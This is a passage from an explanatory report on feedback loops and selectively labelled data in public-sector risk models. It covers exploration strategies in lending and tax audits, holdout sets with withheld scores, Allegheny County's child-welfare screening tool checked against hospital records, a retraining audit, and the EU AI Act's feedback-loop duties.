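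- **Counterfactual utility:** it makes no random loans but includes estimated gains and losses on rejected applicants when it trains the model.

The first four methods performed similarly. When the simulated data contained historical bias and errors in the recorded repayments, the counterfactual method left much smaller gaps between the two groups without reducing profit. With unbiased data, its profit was slightly lower.

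Exploration may have made little difference because the lender knew everyone's outcome in the first quarter and so never had to recover from a bad start. The counterfactual method's success is also hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues define a refusal as valuable if the applicant would have defaulted, but their printed training formula counts it as valuable if the applicant would have repaid.

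The argument for uncertainty-aware exploration is that people from groups with little data shouldn't lose out because the model's predictions about them are uncertain. That works in lending, where exploration means lending to a group that banks used to exclude. In child protection or fraud detection, the same rule would send more investigators to small minorities because the agency knows little about them. An agency using it would need to cap each group's share of the random checks.

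### Combining random and targeted tax audits

Henderson and colleagues tested several of these designs on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the result for every return, including those a given method didn't pick. Each method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The choices in the first two years were random. The researchers repeated the test on 20 subsamples of the data.

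| How the method chose returns | Underpaid tax found | Bias in the estimated average underpayment | Typical variation in that estimate | Audits that changed almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Extra credit for uncertain predictions | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Mostly highest predictions, some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
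| Random, with better odds for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing the returns with the highest predictions found the most money, although its lead over the other targeted methods was within the margin of error. A system that doesn't explore therefore won't necessarily get trapped. Henderson and colleagues suggest that noisy predictions and yearly changes in the population caused the model to select different kinds of return anyway. They caution that this variation might not be enough with a larger population and budget.

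The same method gave badly biased estimates for taxpayers as a whole. An agency that used such a model to estimate the size of its problem would be wrong by about a sixth. Making even 10% of the audits random cut the bias by more than half.

The researchers developed the fourth method in the table themselves. It can select some of the riskiest returns outright, then sorts the rest into groups by predicted underpayment and draws at random within each group, giving returns in riskier groups a higher chance of selection. Because every return's chance of selection is known, reweighting can estimate the average without bias, though any single estimate can still be far off. Setting a minimum chance for every group makes the estimates steadier but reduces revenue somewhat.

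The method that favoured uncertain predictions audited more high-income people without finding more money. Predictions for them were less accurate, probably in part because their underpayments vary so much, and more audits wouldn't remove this uncertainty. Similarly, if half the hotline calls of a certain kind turn out to involve harm, each one will always be hard to predict, however many cases the agency has seen. Exploration should therefore depend on how well the agency knows the rate of harm for that kind of call, not on how unpredictable each call is.

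These lessons apply most directly to benefit checks, which, like tax audits, look for a sum of money. They apply less directly to child welfare screening, where foster placement is a weaker measure of the underlying problem and a needless investigation harms a family more than an audit does.

### Exploration that shrinks as evidence accumulates

An agency that has checked a kind of case many times learns little from another check. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out when to stop if everyone looks the same on record. Each accepted person is either a success, worth 1 − c, or a failure, worth −c. For a benefit office, accepting a person means checking their case, a success is finding an overpayment, and c is the success rate at which checks break even.

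If later results count for less than present ones, the best policy is to keep accepting people until the success rate so far falls to a limit, then stop for good. That limit starts below c and rises towards it as evidence accumulates, so a rate slightly below c is acceptable early on, when it might be bad luck, but not after hundreds of cases.

Early leniency is worthwhile if enough claims of the same kind will follow. Suppose c is 10% and a new kind of claim has a success rate of either 4% or 12%, with equal probability. The average is 8%, so checking 100 claims produces an expected net loss equivalent to 2 successes. If those checks show which rate is correct and another 1,000 claims follow, the office has a 50% chance of a net gain equivalent to 20 successes, or 10 on average. If only 100 more follow, the average gain is 1, which is less than the initial loss.

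Wei's policy does not choose people at random, so it avoids some of the objections to random decisions. But it treats people differently depending on when they arrive, a problem Wei calls "sequence unfairness". Early loan applicants are approved more readily, while at a hotline the early families would face more investigations. The office may also stop checking a kind of claim that is worth checking because the first few checks happened to turn out badly, and it would never discover the mistake. When Wei gives later results the same weight as present ones, the best policies always keep some chance of accepting people.

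The theory assumes a constant success rate, but real rates change, so an agency has good reason to keep a minimum level of exploration. Checking 0.5% of 10,000 closed calls takes 50 investigations a year. Over four years, this gives the same precision as the 200 investigations in the first example, as long as the rate stays steady. Yang and colleagues also tried basing the amount of exploration on the gap between the model's observed and expected number of errors, so that a sudden rise in errors would lead to more checks.

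### Lighter checks and differences between staff

Exploration can stop short of a full investigation. Yang and colleagues consider cheaper "intermediate actions", such as a small loan before a large one or an internship before a permanent job. Some unsuitable people pass these easier tests, so the labels are less reliable. In their analysis, a lender that used intermediate actions corrected its model more slowly but could lose less money overall, especially when a full-scale mistake was expensive and few applicants remained.

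For a light check, a hotline might speak to the child's school or doctor, where the law allows it, and a benefit office might ask for one recent payslip. Suppose such a check detects half of the harm and never raises a false alarm. With a true rate of 3%, 200 checks would find about 3 cases, and the agency would double that number to allow for the ones it missed. It would need about 400 light checks to match the precision of 200 full investigations. It would also have to fully investigate at least some of the same families to learn that the check detects half of the harm.

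Agencies can also compare lenient and strict screeners, as described earlier, which requires assigning calls at random but leaves every decision to a person's judgement. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that the decision-maker who selects the most cases provides the highest lower limit on the true risk, provided that no one else is more likely to select any kind of case. An agency that does not assign calls at random could start doing so without changing anyone's authority to decide.

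A small lottery can then reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the earlier example of three screeners, the most active one closed only 100 of 1,000 calls without investigation, which put the true rate of harm between 9.8% and 19.8%. Suppose the agency investigates 25 of those 100 calls, drawn at random, and finds harm in one. The estimate for all 1,000 calls becomes 10.2%, and its plausible range shrinks to between 9.8% and 11.8%. The drawback is that the other 24 investigations found nothing.

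## Retraining rules, outside outcomes and legal duties

An agency that won't investigate families at random can still limit what a new model learns from an old one. It can train only on records from before the first model, store enough detail to work out later how staff chose cases, or hide the score from staff in a small share of cases. None of these methods produces labels for types of cases that staff never investigate.

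### Training only on records from before deployment

If analysts train every version only on cases that staff decided without a score, earlier versions cannot affect the labels, although the screeners' own choices still do. Version 2 of the AFST met this condition because its training referrals ended in 2014, before the tool was in use.

Old records become less useful as databases change. Allegheny County DHS explains that Version 2 dropped the public benefits data used in Version 1 because those records no longer matched the data behind the original model. It also dropped most of the behavioural health predictors because the definitions of diagnoses had changed and the developers lacked the information to convert the old categories into the new ones.

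The link between predictors and harm can change too. In the earlier example where an investigation cuts harm from 20% to 10%, retraining immediately makes the model underestimate the risk without an investigation by 10 percentage points. A model that still predicts 20% would take ten years to be equally wrong if that risk rose by 1 point a year, or two and a half years if it rose by 4 points a year, perhaps because of a local drug crisis.

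An agency may also be unable to rebuild an old training set. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the county expunges unfounded reports after as little as one year and 120 days but keeps founded ones much longer. Analysts who rebuilt the data years later would therefore miss some reports that were on a family's file on the day of the call. The agency could avoid this by saving a copy of the data at the time, if it can legally keep one.

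### Recording how staff chose cases

Analysts who want to train on newer cases can reweight them, but they need to know how likely each case was to be investigated. That chance depends partly on which version of the model was in use.

Suppose one kind of family scored 19 under the first version and 9 under the second, and the agency received 1,000 calls about such families under each. Staff investigated 800 of the first 1,000 calls and found harm in 80. They investigated 200 of the second 1,000 and found harm in 40. Pooling the investigated calls gives a rate of 120 / 1,000, or 12%. If the agency recorded the version for each call, analysts can weight the two periods separately:

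(80/0.8 + 40/0.2) / 2,000 = 15%

This estimate is right only if staff had no hidden information.

The agency has to store the score and the predictors on the day of the call, because an AFST score changes when the underlying data change, and running the model again later may not reproduce the score the screener saw. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services keeps the scores for quality assurance and evaluation. Its managers review monthly reports on the tool, and staff can report a score that looks wrong. The staff's reports would be worth keeping with the scores, because they may point to facts missing from the model.

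### Withholding the score in some cases

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding scores from staff for a random set of cases. Staff handle these cases as they would without a model, and analysts fit the next version of the model only to these cases. At a hotline, chance would determine which calls get a score, but staff would still decide which calls to investigate.

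People who received a score but no intervention are not a substitute for this group, because staff chose not to act in those cases, often for reasons missing from the data. For example, staff may have closed a call about a high-scoring family because the caller said something reassuring.

The group should be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it loses whatever benefit the score brings. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the trade-off as

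total cost = k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here N is the total number of cases, n is the number without a score, k₁ is the average cost of a case without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost of a case scored by a model trained on n cases. Suppose training on n cases instead of an unlimited number adds a/n to the average cost of a scored case. The best n is then about √(aN/g), where g is how much scoring by a model with unlimited training data would reduce the average cost of a case.

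Take a hotline with 40,000 calls, where such a model would prevent 5 harms per 1,000 calls (g = 0.005) and a is 2. The best size is √(2 × 40,000 / 0.005) = 4,000 calls:

| Calls without a score | Extra harms among those calls | Extra harms from errors in the next model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 78 | 83 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| 4,000 | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| 7,000 | 35 | 9 | 44 |

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because a group that is 3,000 calls too small does much more damage than one that is 3,000 too large. The best size grows with the square root of the number of cases, so a hotline with four times as many calls would need a group only twice as large.

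Their worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy, that helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, one method gave a best size of 10,271 women and another gave 13,313, each about 3% of the total. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. The researchers used artificial data to estimate how accuracy improves with more training cases.

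They also compared this approach with never retraining and with retraining on everyone. If true risks keep changing and better scores lead to better decisions, the total loss under either alternative grows at least in proportion to the population size, N. With a withheld-score group and suitably frequent updates, it grows more slowly, roughly as N^(2/3).

A hotline would learn less from such a group than this theory suggests. Staff would still close many of the calls without a score, so those families would have no placement label. Placements are also rare. At the Colorado trial's rate of about 2%, a group of 4,000 children would include only about 80. That might be enough to check whether scores are too high or too low overall, but hardly enough to refit a model like Version 2 of the AFST, which uses 126 weighted predictors.

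Staff may also apply what they have learned from scores to cases that have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having different staff handle cases with and without scores, where that is ethically acceptable.

The main ethical objection is that some people are denied a useful tool. The fall in injury admissions in the Colorado trial suggests how much they might lose. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives give the whole population a worse model. Their argument is strongest where existing practice is good and a missing score does little harm. An agency that is unwilling to leave anyone without a score has to accept less accurate updates.

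### Checking the model against hospital records

Comparing the scores with outcomes that another organisation records is useful because placement partly reflects the agency's own habits. The AFST's developers linked the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use.

For Version 2, they compared hospital visits after high-risk referrals with those after other referrals. The results are odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 10% of children had an injury visit after other referrals, a ratio of 1.73 would mean about 16% did after high-risk ones.

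| Children | Injury | Abusive injury | Suicide | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) | 1.71 (1.48–1.97) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |
| Black | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |
| Other | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

The injury results are good evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's own decisions. The link between scores and injuries is weaker for Black children, perhaps because a larger share of Black families are labeled high-risk, which makes the label less specific to the children in most danger.

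Cancer serves as a comparison because maltreatment doesn't cause it. Among children who are not Black, the ratio for cancer is 1.68, higher than the 1.60 for abusive injury. Allegheny County DHS sees no strong correlation between cancer and the scores, and it goes too far in concluding from this that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. Cancer is rare and the interval is wide, so chance may explain some of the high cancer ratio. But the scores may also partly reflect which families use this hospital or have more health problems in general.

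Most injuries are unrelated to maltreatment. *Risk of Maltreatment-Related Injury* (Lee, Gonzalez-Izquierdo and Gilbert, 2012) examined 260,294 admissions of children under five to English hospitals for fractures or head and neck injuries, and found maltreatment-related codes in 3.2%. If that share held in Pittsburgh, doubling maltreatment injuries would raise all injuries by only about 3%. Much of the 1.73 therefore probably comes from other hazards, such as unsafe housing, or from maltreatment that doctors didn't record.

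Hospital records also miss many maltreated children. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants*, 70% of the children studied had no documented injury before doctors diagnosed maltreatment. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model that used only medical bills to identify maltreatment. It flagged 98.5% of maltreated children but correctly cleared only 9.5% of the others.

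Hospital records are also not fully independent of the agency. Some parents avoid hospitals because they fear a report, and an investigator may send a child to a doctor who finds an old injury. A successful investigation can prevent an injury, which makes a correct high score look wrong. Doctors also report suspicious injuries to the hotline, so an injury can cause the referral that produces the score. The odds ratios count only visits after the referral, which avoids this last problem for the injury that prompted the call.

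Even so, an outside outcome can help an agency choose a label. The developers dropped Version 1's model of new referrals partly because they found it added nothing to the placement model's ability to identify children with hospital-treated injuries.

### An audit for each new version

An agency can check for a retraining loop before it replaces a model:

1. **Keep a fixed set of cases.** Include calls that staff closed, store the predictors as they stood on the day, and never train on these cases.
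2. **Score the set with the old and new versions.** List the kinds of family that moved most, especially across a threshold for a default decision.
3. **Count the labels behind each move.** Find out how many newly investigated families of that kind the new training data contain.
4. **Track where labels come from.** Calculate the share that come from high-scored cases, and compare it with the share of all calls that score high.
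5. **Test both versions on an outside outcome.** If the agency has a withheld-score group, test them on that group too.
6. **Keep the old version if a large change has little evidence behind it.** Get more labels for those families before replacing it.

Suppose 300 families in the fixed set drop below the high-risk threshold under the new version, and 200 of them recently moved to the county. If the new data contain only 12 labels for recent arrivals, the agency has little reason to trust the drop. It would also be a warning if the new version predicted placement better but hospital-treated injuries worse, because its scores may reflect the agency's habits more than harm.

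High-scored cases can supply a larger share of the labels simply because more calls score high, as partly happened in Allegheny County. The fourth step therefore compares labels with calls. The fixed set will also become outdated, so the agency should start a new one every few years and use the old and new sets together for a while.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once they are on sale or in use. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain.

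Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples:

| Use | Classification |
|---|---|
| Flagging benefit applications for a fraud investigation | High-risk |
| Scoring people for social housing or unemployment benefits | High-risk |
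| Deciding who gets limited home care first | High-risk |
| Identifying people who need preventive care, without affecting their access to it | Outside this category |
| Translating an application for benefits | Inside the category, but exempt as a narrow task |

A model like Rotterdam's would almost certainly count, because the category also covers decisions to revoke or reclaim benefits. It is less clear whether a model that screens calls to a child protection hotline would count, because none of these examples involves one and an investigation is not obviously a benefit or service. A model that decides which families receive support would fit more easily. The European Commission describes the examples in its draft guidelines as non-exhaustive.

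It is also unclear whether the feedback rule covers a model that analysts refit once a year. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read it as applying only to online learning, where a model updates continuously as data arrive. They add that other systems may still have to address feedback loops under Article 15(1), which requires appropriate accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, an article in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, suggests a broader reading, using the example of a screening tool that receives outcome data only for the candidates it advanced.

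Rotterdam claimed that its algorithm was not self-learning because people took part in the training. On the narrow reading, an agency could use this argument to escape Article 15(4) by having an analyst start each update, even though the data would carry the same errors forward. The broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better, but the phrase "continue to learn" can support either. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, report that the draft guidelines from May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties themselves will follow.

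This argument is weaker under Article 10, which requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. This duty applies whether or not the system learns continuously.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for systems listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining the same kind of model on newer records would count as such a change. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, the substance of the duties has not changed.

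Article 4a, added by the same amendment, allows an agency that uses a high-risk system to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article specifically mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. It sets strict safeguards but does not require agencies to check for bias.

Medical regulation offers a comparison. According to Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, the EU treats each update of a medical risk model as a new model that needs approval, while the US lets developers update a model without seeking approval again. They warn that the US approach could let bias introduced by retraining go undetected.
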